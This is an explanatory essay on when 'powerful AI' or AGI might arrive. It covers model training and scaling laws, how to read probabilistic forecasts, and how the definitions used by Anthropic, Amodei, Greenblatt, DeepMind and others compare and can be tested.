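# When Powerful AI Might Arrive: Definitions, Forecasts and How to Judge Them

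## Background: how AI systems improve and what a forecast of them says

The AI company Anthropic uses the term "powerful AI" for a system that has the intellect of a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work on its own through any digital interface a person can use. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that such systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Other companies, researchers and forecasters have published dates for similar systems, which they more often call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Judging any of these dates requires understanding how AI systems improve and what a forecaster claims by naming a year.

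### Language models and pretraining

These systems are built around a large language model. A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris". To write, the computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a parameter. "Large" refers to the number of parameters, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) puts at billions, and now possibly trillions, for the biggest models.

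In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text. At each point, an algorithm compares the network's prediction with the token that really follows, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the true next token. A model that always gave the true token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

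Compute means the amount of calculation that training or running a model uses. Because the network runs on every training example, training compute grows in proportion to parameters times data, as *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) explains. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as these quantities grow. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the classic figures for parameters $N$, dataset size $D$ and compute $C$, each relation holding when the other quantities are not the bottleneck:

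$$L \propto N^{-0.076}, \qquad L \propto D^{-0.095}, \qquad L \propto C^{-0.050}$$

The exponents are small. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes roughly 10,000 times more parameters and about a million times more compute. The laws became influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude, so a company can train some small models cheaply and predict how a very expensive one will perform. The ratio of data to parameters also matters. A model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same training compute because its developers trained it on four times as much data.

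Scaling laws are less firmly established than the name suggests. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that the exponents may not be universal and that the power-law form may itself be an artefact of how researchers fit the curves. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a survey that found estimates from small models unreliable, but its own results show regular laws even at a few million parameters, given rigorous tuning. The larger problem for forecasting dates is that the laws predict loss at guessing the next token, and there is no accepted formula for turning a given loss into an ability such as running a research project.

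Still, bigger models tend to be more capable. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026, Rob Wiblin discusses Anthropic's Mythos, which was rumoured to have about five times the parameters of the company's previous largest models. On Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, Mythos delivered about six months of progress in three months, after which the old pace seemed to return. Wiblin takes this to mean that a new, larger pretraining run gives a one-off jump. As Wiblin says, that rests on two data points, but it is a good reason to be wary of inferring a new trend from a single release.

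### From imitation to attempting tasks

Helen Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* points out that pretraining is a form of imitation, since it pushes the model to recreate patterns in text that people wrote. All later training is called post-training. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, distinguishes the main post-training methods by what judges the answers. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model good answers to copy. Preference tuning scores the model's own answers with a learned model of what people like. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores them with a program, such as a software test or a comparison with a known answer.

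RLVR is the method behind much of the recent progress. In one training step, for example, the model receives a mathematics problem and writes eight attempts. A program checks each final answer and awards 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two are right, the average score is 0.25. The simplest version of group relative policy optimisation, a popular algorithm, subtracts this average from each score, which gives 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. It then adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in the successful attempts become more probable and those in the failures less so. Nobody has to show the model a solution, but if all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) identifies the method's main difficulty as exploring a vast space of answers where rewards are rare.

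The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training that emerged in 2025. He noted that models trained this way spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations and going back when stuck. The text of these steps is the model's chain of thought. Generating it takes extra compute when the model is used, which gives developers another way to improve performance besides a larger training run.

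Researchers disagree about how much new ability this adds. Verma, working with small models on one or a few chips, concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do but does not expand it. One test is to let the original model try each problem many times. If training only made existing successes more frequent, the original should catch up with the trained one as the number of tries increases. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), three of the trained versions stayed ahead on competition mathematics at every number of tries up to 32. This is some evidence against Verma's conclusion, although 32 tries is not many and the original might catch up with more.

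An agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools, without a person directing each step, whereas a chatbot answers and stops. Both can use the same language model. They differ in the surrounding software, or scaffolding, which gives an agent's model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes out an action, the scaffolding executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model runs again. The loop continues until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the budget runs out.

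Agents were disappointing for much of 2025 and then quite suddenly became useful. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, dates the change to November 2025, especially for coding. Wiblin attributes it to the chance of a mistake at each step falling low enough for agents to complete long chains of steps. Steady improvement can look sudden to users because the chance of failure compounds over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, it finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, since real agents can notice and fix some mistakes.

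### Why coding and mathematics improved fastest

RLVR needs an automatic check, and such checks work much better for some tasks than for others. In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The best tasks have answers that everyone agrees on, checks that take seconds and can be run in bulk, a close match between passing the check and being good, and a way to rank attempts by quality. A sudoku is slow to solve but trivial to check. In contrast, anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it improves health would take years.

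Like sudoku, coding and mathematics often have answers that are easy to check. Software either passes its tests or fails them, and many mathematical problems have a known answer. Wiblin reports that METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, and many others consider the density of feedback the best single predictor of where AI advances fastest. AI companies have also put more effort into coding than into any other skill, because programmers are expensive and the companies badly want to automate their own research.

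Wei's law is best taken as a rule of thumb. Part of the evidence for it is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check. But Wei also observes that hard-to-check benchmarks tend not to become popular, so the sample leaves out most of the cases that could count against the law.

A forecast of general ability depends more on whether training on checkable tasks also improves performance on other tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* gives some evidence. Its base model scored 58.5 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with almost no programming among them, raised that score by 24.4 points. A version trained on ordinary chat, with a learned judge and no answer key, gained nearly as much (23.8 points) and almost matched the mathematics-trained version at mathematics. So gains transfer easily between checkable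 fields, and at this scale they do not depend much on training with an answer key. The quality of open-ended answers, by contrast, varied with the training method. Wiblin regards how much training on checkable work improves performance on messy tasks (those with unclear goals, slow feedback and no automatic check) as one of the main unknowns that separate early forecasts from late ones.

### What a forecast with a date asserts

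When careful forecasters name a year, they are summarizing probabilities spread over many years. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2032 and 80% by the end of 2045, leaving 20% for later or never. Their median forecast is 2032, because they think AGI is as likely to arrive by the end of that year as it is to arrive later or never. Readers can easily mistake the median for the year in which the forecaster expects AGI to arrive. Forecasters prefer medians to averages partly because an average arrival date can't be calculated if there is some chance that AGI never arrives.

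A forecaster's median also moves later as time passes without AGI, even if the forecaster has not changed their mind about anything. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. If 2027 ends without AGI, the forecaster must drop the 10% and scale the remaining 90% up to 100%. The chance of arrival by the end of 2032 is then 40/90, or 44%, so the median is now later than 2032.

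Many public forecasts are made in words, and their meaning depends heavily on the verb. "AGI could arrive by 2027" rules out only a probability close to zero, so someone who thinks the chance is 5% can say it honestly. "AGI will probably arrive by 2027" means the chance is above 50%. "AGI will arrive by 2027" means it is nearly certain, and the forecast is wrong if 2027 passes without AGI. Listeners confuse these claims. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews research on how people interpret such phrases. With quantities, "can" suggests the top of a range and "will" the bottom, so people expect a battery that "can" last ten hours to last at most ten, and one that "will" last ten hours to last at least ten. If dates work similarly, "could emerge as soon as late 2026" gives the early end of the range the speaker expects, and a headline that replaces "could" with "will"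 changes the forecast.

People interpret even phrases that sound like probabilities very differently. Teigen cites a study in which people's translations of "not certain" ranged from 5% to 70%. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested four ways of presenting phrases such as "very likely" on 924 people, because readers vary in how they interpret them and often ignore official definitions. British intelligence analysts use a fixed scale. In the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), "likely" means about 55% to 75% and "highly likely" about 80% to 90%, and the guidance warns against "might" where it hides the lack of a clear judgement. Few AI forecasters define their terms so strictly. Wiblin would be "shocked" by full automation of AI research in 2026, finds it "imaginable" in 2027 and thinks it "plausible" in 2028. The order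 is clear, but a reader cannot tell whether "plausible" means 15% or 45%.

A forecaster is well calibrated if things they call 50% likely happen about half the time, things they call 90% likely happen about nine times in ten, and so on. If a forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 50% chance each and all ten happen, those probabilities were probably too low. But even ten results are a weak test, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see anywhere from three to seven of the events happen in 89% of such sets.

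A single result is weaker evidence still, but it carries some information. Suppose Ana gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date, Ben gave it 10%, and the date passes without it. Ben had given that outcome 90% and Ana 50%, so the evidence favours Ben by 1.8 to 1, which is too little to dismiss Ana's judgment. If Ana had said 95%, she would have given only 5% to that outcome, and the ratio would be 18 to 1, enough to raise serious doubts about her judgment.

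AGI forecasts have hardly any track record. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Teigen notes that people's intuitive probabilities are generally overconfident compared with actual hit rates, which is a reason to widen most published ranges a little. It also helps to state how well founded a probability is, as the UK guidance does with a separate rating for analytical confidence. For example, a 50% probability of AGI by 2032 may change a lot after the next model release, while a fair coin's probability of landing heads will stay at 50%.

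### Capability, release and economic effect

Two forecasters can also disagree about the date because they are forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built the system; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. Their example is a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, both of whom may be right.

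AI capabilities can exist before the public has access to them. Wiblin recounts that in May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model the public could not use had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Outsiders depend on companies to disclose such results, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that little is publicly known about the systems companies use internally. People who watch only released products will therefore tend to date a capability too late, while those who rely on company announcements risk dating it too early, because the claims may be impossible to check.

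Releasing a powerful AI system may not change the economy soon either. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They doubt that AI will take as long, because software spreads almost instantly (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough AI might help with its own deployment. Still, slow economic growth in 2027 or fast growth in AI revenue would be poor evidence of whether powerful AI exists.

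### The order of judging

This suggests that the first step in judging a forecast of powerful AI is to define what would count as arrival, including which of these events is meant. This should be done before looking at the evidence, because it is easy to change a definition afterwards to suit the result. The second step is to set out the published dates so they can be compared, each with its own definition and probability. The third is to measure present systems against each part of the definition, from scientific and mathematical ability to unaided digital work and the control of physical equipment.

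The judge can only then extrapolate trends in the tasks AI can complete and in the compute, chips, power and money behind it. Trends can speed up or slow down, so the judge has to ask how much AI will speed up AI research and whether some missing ability will hold progress back. The last step is scoring the forecast, which should be based on the forecaster's own words and probabilities.

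## Deciding what counts as powerful AI

Anthropic has published two definitions of powerful AI, and a system could meet one without meeting the other. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the longer one, which lists six properties, for his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeated it in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. The shorter one lists four properties and appears in a document Anthropic (2025) sent to the White House science office in March 2025, alongside the company's forecast that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or 2027.

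### The six properties and the four

Amodei dislikes the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and too closely tied to science fiction. His 2024 essay is about what powerful AI could do for health, poverty and government in the five to ten years after it arrives. He defined powerful AI to mark the start of that period, not to give outsiders a test they could apply.

| Property | Amodei's essays, 2024 and 2026 | Anthropic's submission, 2025 |
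|---|---|---|
| Intellect | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines |
| Digital work | Has every interface a person working remotely has, and uses them more skilfully than the most capable humans | Can navigate every interface a person doing digital work has |
| Independence | Completes tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary | Reasons through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when needed |
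| Physical tools | Has no body, but can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections |
| Copies and speed | Millions of copies can run on the computers that trained it, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Absent |
| Teamwork | Copies can work separately or together, as people do | Absent |

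Most of the changes make the definition easier to meet. "Smarter than" became "matching or exceeding". The comparison with the most capable humans at computer work disappeared, and so did Amodei's examples of what the intellect should achieve (proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and writing difficult software from scratch).

The loss of the clause on copies and speed probably matters most. Suppose a model reaches Nobel level only by making a thousand attempts at each problem and keeping the best. It could meet the submission's definition, but a cluster with room for a million simultaneous attempts would then hold the equivalent of only a thousand researchers. The hard part is combining speed and numbers with a laureate's intellect. Speed alone was never a demanding condition, since the models of 2024 could already, as Amodei notes, read a page in a couple of seconds and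 write one in about twenty.

After listing the four properties, Anthropic's submission offers Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as a helpful way to picture powerful AI. The phrase could be read as implying the missing clauses, since a country has many people, but Anthropic's web announcement of the submission gives the same four properties without it. It seems fairest to judge the March 2025 forecast by those four, and to treat the six as a stricter version that Amodei still uses.

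### What the clauses leave open

There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, programming or engineering, so "Nobel Prize winner" has to mean someone of similar standing in each field. "Most" is harder to define. Amodei's essay lists biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing, followed by "etc." If only those five counted, a system could qualify on three of them and be mediocre at biology, the field where he expects some of the greatest benefits. The submission refers to most disciplines "including" biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering, which suggests that all four are required and that weakness in biology alone would disqualify a system.

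Neither text specifies whether the standard is an average laureate or the best one, or whether the laureate is working in their own field. The second question matters more because matching a prize-winning chemist at mathematics would be fairly easy. The sensible comparison is with leading biologists in biology, leading mathematicians in mathematics and so on, a standard no single person could meet. The essay Keep the Future Human acknowledges this about its own definition of "full" AGI, which requires top-expert performance on essentially all cognitive tasks. Only a large group of top experts collectively has that kind of intelligence.

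Nobel committees reward discoveries, often decades later, whereas the submission refers to "intellectual capabilities". If an AI had to make a great discovery before it counted as powerful, confirmation might come years after it arrived, because experiments on cells, animals and people take time however clever the experimenter is. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on defining AGI, recommends judging what a system could do, not what people have used it for. That supports reading the definition as a test of ability. But observers can infer ability only from results, and one spectacular result might come from luck, a vast search or an unusually suitable problem. Repeated results in several fields, at about the rate leading scientists produce them, would be much stronger evidence.

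Amodei's version is oddly strict about digital work. A system needs a laureate's intellect in only most fields, but it must beat the most capable humans at everything a person can do through a computer, including making videos and directing staff. Taken literally, this is harder to meet than the Nobel clause. The submission sets no level of skill for digital work, so a system that completed tasks only after many failed attempts would technically pass. A reasonable middle reading is to require the skill of a good professional.

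"Days or weeks" could refer to human time or machine time, as Ryan Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025). At 10 to 100 times human speed, a system would finish a person's 40-hour week of work in between 24 minutes and four hours. If the system ran nonstop for a week, it would do 1,680 to 16,800 hours of human work, or roughly ten months to eight years of full-time work. The submission's wording, about reasoning "over extended periods", suggests machine time. Human time is the better measure, though, because a slow or error-prone system can run for weeks and achieve very little.

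Neither text specifies a success rate. The submission compares the system to "a highly capable employee", and an employee who failed half of their assignments would not fit that description. Time horizons are usually measured at a 50% success rate, so a system with a week-long time horizon probably falls short.

Controlling laboratory equipment might mean only sending instructions to an automated laboratory and reading the results, or it might include noticing that a tube has leaked and dealing with it. Amodei's discussion of biology suggests the easier requirement, since he expects AI to run experiments by controlling laboratory robots or "simply telling humans which experiments to run". If that is enough, the requirement to control physical equipment adds little to the requirement to work digitally.

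A definition of powerful AI also has to specify how much surrounding software to include. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments whose goals the agent has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Amodei allows powerful AI to consist of several interacting models, so it seems right to judge a model in the best set-up anyone has built for it.

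### Greenblatt's tests of arrival

Greenblatt avoids many of these problems by asking what powerful AI would be able to automate. He proposes three tests:

- **AI research.** AI could advance AI without human help, at least as fast as human researchers would with the same data and compute. People might still settle an occasional question about priorities.
- **Remote scientific research.** In most relevant fields, AI could do virtually all the research that people can do remotely at any one company or laboratory, once it has enough context.
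- **Remote office work.** AI could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs, or tasks within them, that people can do remotely. Enough copies could run to cover perhaps a quarter or more of such work in America, if companies devoted the computers to it and regulation allowed it.

Greenblatt would consider the prediction clearly false if AI is obviously incapable of all three at the start of July 2027. The rule is less clear about mixed results. For example, if AI had fully automated AI research but not office work, the prediction would be neither clearly false nor clearly right.

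The cut-off comes from Anthropic's web announcement, which gives the window as "late 2026 or early 2027". Greenblatt takes "early 2027" to mean the first four months of 2027, then extends it to six to be generous. The window in the submission is "late 2026 or 2027", which runs to the end of 2027.

The AI research test is the most useful of the three, because AI companies will try hard to automate their own research and their employees should be able to tell when they have succeeded. The other two could take longer to settle, because an AI needs time to learn the particulars of a job and the best systems may stay inside the companies that built them.

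All three tests go beyond what Anthropic wrote, since neither of its definitions mentions automating AI research or replacing office workers. Greenblatt infers these abilities from the intellect, independence and millions of fast copies, and he invites correction if he has misread the prediction. His inference relies heavily on the clause about copies and speed, which he takes from Amodei's essay. The submission lacks this clause, but he argues that the two texts are similar enough to imply the same level of capability. Without the clause, the claim about a quarter of American remote office work has no textual basis.

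The step from individuals to organisations is also questionable. A research laboratory benefits from having people who think differently, and a million copies of one model might share the same blind spots. Such a model could do any single job in the laboratory but still be unable to run it alone. Greenblatt raises this possibility himself but sets it aside because it would fit badly with "a country of geniuses", which is a fair but not decisive argument.

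In other respects his tests are easier than Anthropic's definitions. They leave out physical equipment, and they don't require a Nobel laureate's intellect, since very many fast, competent researchers might keep AI progress going at the human pace even if none were geniuses. Full automation of AI research would therefore be strong evidence that powerful AI is near, but not proof that it has arrived.

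### Other thresholds, from easier to harder

Many people who talk about AGI don't define it. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." As AGI Society points out, neither gave a definition or a test. Lee (2026) makes the same complaint in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* about the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without explaining what would count.

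Among those who define their terms, Morris and colleagues offer the most convenient scale. They grade a general system against adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of Finnish translation would compare it only with people who know Finnish. "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile. The top two levels, reproduced on the blog Zbigatron, require reaching the 99th percentile and outperforming every human. No level requires physical tasks, but a system must be able to learn new skills.

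The table below puts the main thresholds in rough order of difficulty.

| Threshold | Standard of performance | Range of work |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" | A typical person | The cognitive tasks most people do |
| Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | The median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks |
| High-level machine intelligence, first wording | A typical human | Most professions |
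| OpenAI's charter | Better than humans | Most economically valuable work |
| Definition used by the LEAP expert panel | Better than top-10% experts | 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost |
| Powerful AI, 2025 submission | Nobel Prize winners | Most disciplines, plus long digital tasks and control of equipment |
| Powerful AI, Amodei's essays | As above or better | As above, with millions of fast copies |
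| Legg's "full AGI" | The greatest human achievements | The entire range of human cognition |
| High-level machine intelligence, second wording | Better than humans | Every task |
| Full automation of labour | Good enough to replace workers | All work, in practice |

Some of these placements are debatable. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than humans at most work with economic value, but it does not specify which humans. Morris and colleagues place this standard at the 99th percentile, while Sarma and colleagues describe a similar one as working "at or above human level". The charter is also unclear about whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues doubt that it does, since OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. If physical work does count, the charter's standard could be harder to meet than Anthropic's definitions, because much valuable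 work takes place in kitchens, in hospitals and on building sites.

The larger difficulty is that these definitions differ in both how good the system has to be and how many gaps it may have. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, describes a test for minimal AGI in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. The system would first have to pass a suite of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams with full access to its workings would then spend months looking for something ordinary that it cannot do, and it would qualify only if they found nothing. A system could prove famous theorems and still fail because it loses track of a simple conversation. Anthropic's "most disciplines" standard allows more gaps, so powerful AI might arrive before minimal AGI, even though it sounds far more advanced.

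*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) makes such gaps visible by scoring AI systems against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a well-established theory of human intelligence to divide this standard into ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception. According to Sarma and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with serious weaknesses in long-term memory. The scores for each area are more informative than the total, because a system could get the same total by being fairly good at everything or excellent at half of it.

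Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test that doesn't fit into this order. As The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026, he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be excellent evidence of scientific originality, because the model could not simply have read the answer. But failure would not rule out powerful AI, since most Nobel laureates could not have derived general relativity either, and too little text may survive from before 1911 to train a model well. Success in physics would also not show whether the system could manage a month-long software project.

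Surveys of researchers show how much wording matters. Sarma and colleagues give two very different definitions of high-level machine intelligence. One requires machines to perform most professions at a typical human's level, and the other requires them to outperform humans at every task. They also report that the median date for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median for high-level machine intelligence in the same survey. Full automation requires employers to adopt the machines, which explains some of the gap. But 69 years is a long time for employers to adopt machines that already outperform people at every task, so some of the gap probably comes from how researchers respond to the two phrases.

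### Definitions with legal consequences

A vague definition becomes a problem when money depends on it. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once provided that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end when OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces this clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to documents reported by The Information in 2024, the companies had defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 they announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to be the end of the clause.

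The profit test was measurable, but it was the wrong test because a popular product could earn $100 billion without outperforming people at most work. The panel could have considered ability directly, but it would have needed a clearer standard than the charter provides.

OpenAI's public language has also moved away from a single threshold. According to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles the company published in April 2026 focus less on AGI than its 2018 charter did. They refer instead to "each successive level of AI capability" (quoted in Euronews, 2026).

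In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the US government regulate developers whose models take more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train, provided they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). It did not use its definition of powerful AI to set this scope. The proposal concentrates on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Its definition of catastrophic risk follows California's SB 53 and concerns significant death, injury or damage, not general intelligence.

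Sarma and colleagues explain that compute thresholds are appealing because officials can observe compute more easily than ability. They also consider such thresholds crude, because the same amount of compute can produce models of very different ability and a company can design its training to stay just below the limit. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. For now, a model that crosses the legal threshold may be far below Nobel level. Regulators have good reason not to wait for that level, since a system can be dangerous in one area long before it is capable in most.

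Definitions still influence policy. Sarma and colleagues describe exercises in 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### One system under four definitions

A hypothetical system matches leading researchers in biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering on projects that would take a person up to a month. It can use any software and run an automated laboratory. It outperforms skilled professionals at 70% of remote work, measured by economic value. But it remembers nothing once a project ends, so people have to decide which lessons to carry into the next one. Its developer has enough computers to run 50,000 copies.

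This system meets all four properties in Anthropic's 2025 submission. (It fails Amodei's longer definition, which requires millions of copies.)

This system fails Greenblatt's three tests. Without people to carry over lessons from each project, AI research would slow down, and so would research in other laboratories. Seventy percent of remote work falls short of "the vast majority". If nothing better existed in July 2027, Greenblatt would declare the prediction clearly false, even though a system with every property Anthropic listed would already exist.

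Whether the system qualifies under OpenAI's charter depends on whether physical work counts. If only remote work counts, the system qualifies because it outperforms people at 70% of it. If all work counts, and remote work makes up half the total value, the figure drops to 35% and the system does not qualify.

Legg's testers would reject this system fairly quickly because it cannot get to know a colleague over several months and remember what that colleague prefers, as most people can. It therefore fails the threshold at the top of the table, which looked easiest to meet.

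A fair judge of the March 2025 forecast would accept the imagined system as powerful AI, because Anthropic did not promise that the system would remember anything between projects or replace whole laboratories. The judge should settle the open points in advance: laureate-level ability in the four named disciplines, professional skill with software, a success rate well above half on tasks that would take a person several weeks, and equipment that the system can operate through a digital connection. Greenblatt's test of AI research is best used alongside these conditions as an additional sign. It is easier to observe from inside an AI company, and passing it would matter enormously whether or not the rest of the definition had been met.

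## Collecting the published forecasts and making them comparable

Anthropic published two versions of its forecast in March 2025, one much firmer than the other. In its submission to the White House science office, it anticipated that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In its blog post about the submission, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The company credited this expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*, but Amodei was more cautious there, writing that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and that it might also take much longer.

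The blog post's "we expect" implies that arrival by about spring 2027 is more likely than not, which is a stronger claim than "could", a word consistent with almost any probability. The post mentions some new evidence, the release of the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the coding tool Claude Code, but one round of releases is weak support for moving from "possible" to "probable".

The submission also contains a much firmer sentence that few people quote. Before defining its terms, Anthropic told the government that "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." The presidential term ends in January 2029, so the two sentences together imply that powerful AI is a real possibility from late 2026 and nearly certain by January 2029. This is a bold forecast, but it differs from the one in the blog post.

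The firm version is the most widely repeated. Even Sarma and colleagues, in a study of how to interpret such forecasts, quote the blog post's "will emerge" but cite the submission as their source. Anyone collecting forecasts should therefore copy the verb from the original document, along with the time window and the date of the statement.

### Amodei's later dates

Amodei has given several more dates since then, and he tends to be firmer in speech than in print. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that he said at Davos in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 "we will have" systems that are "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". This prediction is unhedged and has a deadline of December 2027, but it uses a different threshold. It compares AI with nearly all humans instead of Nobel laureates, but across nearly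 every task instead of most disciplines.

A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" but could also be considerably further off. More usefully, he saw a "decent chance" that it would arrive within one to two years and "a very strong chance" that it would arrive within the next few. Fortune's news story (2026) kept his uncertainty, reporting that such systems "may materialize" in that time.

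In February 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. He assigned about half of the remaining 10% to disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories, and the other half to the possibility that AI never fully masters tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars. Later he gave his ten-year figure as "99%, 95%". He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three.

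Dario Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that in *Machines of Loving Grace* he had predicted powerful AI "in 2026, maybe 2027", but the essay's forecast was less firm. He added that he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two. Forecasters often remember their old forecasts as more definite than they were, which is another reason to check the original text.

In June 2026, Amodei made the forecast conditional, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws continue "for only a year or two longer". If they do, the forecast puts arrival between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

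Between October 2024 and June 2026, the early end of Amodei's range moved from 2026 to mid-2027. It was a little over a year away at the start of that period and still about a year away at the end. His wording became stronger as the dates moved, from "could" to "decent chance" to "likely", so it isn't quite fair to say that he always puts powerful AI a year or two off. But a reader who remembers only "one to two years" will not notice that the phrase has referred to different years.

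### Converting a ten-year probability into a date

Amodei's 90% within ten years and his 50% within one to three years sound like separate claims. To see whether they fit together, suppose that powerful AI has the same chance $p$ of arriving in each year, given that it has not arrived already. The chance that it fails to arrive for ten years running is $(1-p)^{10}$, which must equal 10%:

$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.1^{1/10} \approx 0.206$$

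A 90% chance over ten years therefore means about 21% a year, which adds up to 37% within two years and 50% within three. So Amodei's most cautious ten-year figure puts the median three years away, at the late end of his hunch. If the ten-year figure is 95%, the yearly chance is 26% and the median is 2.3 years away. At 99%, the yearly chance is 37% and the median is 18 months away. Amodei moves casually from 90% to "99%, 95%", but that change can halve the median, which covers much of the difference between one year and three.

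These numbers also allow a comparison with the blog post. Measured from mid-February 2026, they imply a 24% to 42% chance of arrival by the end of April 2027, and 35% to 58% by the end of that year. Less than a year after Anthropic told the public that it expected powerful AI by early 2027, its chief executive's own figures made that less likely than not. (Part of the difference could come from the threshold, since Amodei's "country of geniuses" includes the millions of copies that the four-part definition omits.)

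The median depends heavily on the assumption that the yearly chance is constant. If the yearly chance instead starts near zero and rises steadily, as it might if some hard problem has to be solved first, the same 90% over ten years puts the median about five and a half years away, in 2031. So 90% by 2036 doesn't by itself support a date in 2027 or 2028. That earlier date rests on Amodei's hunch, which he holds much less firmly than the 90% forecast.

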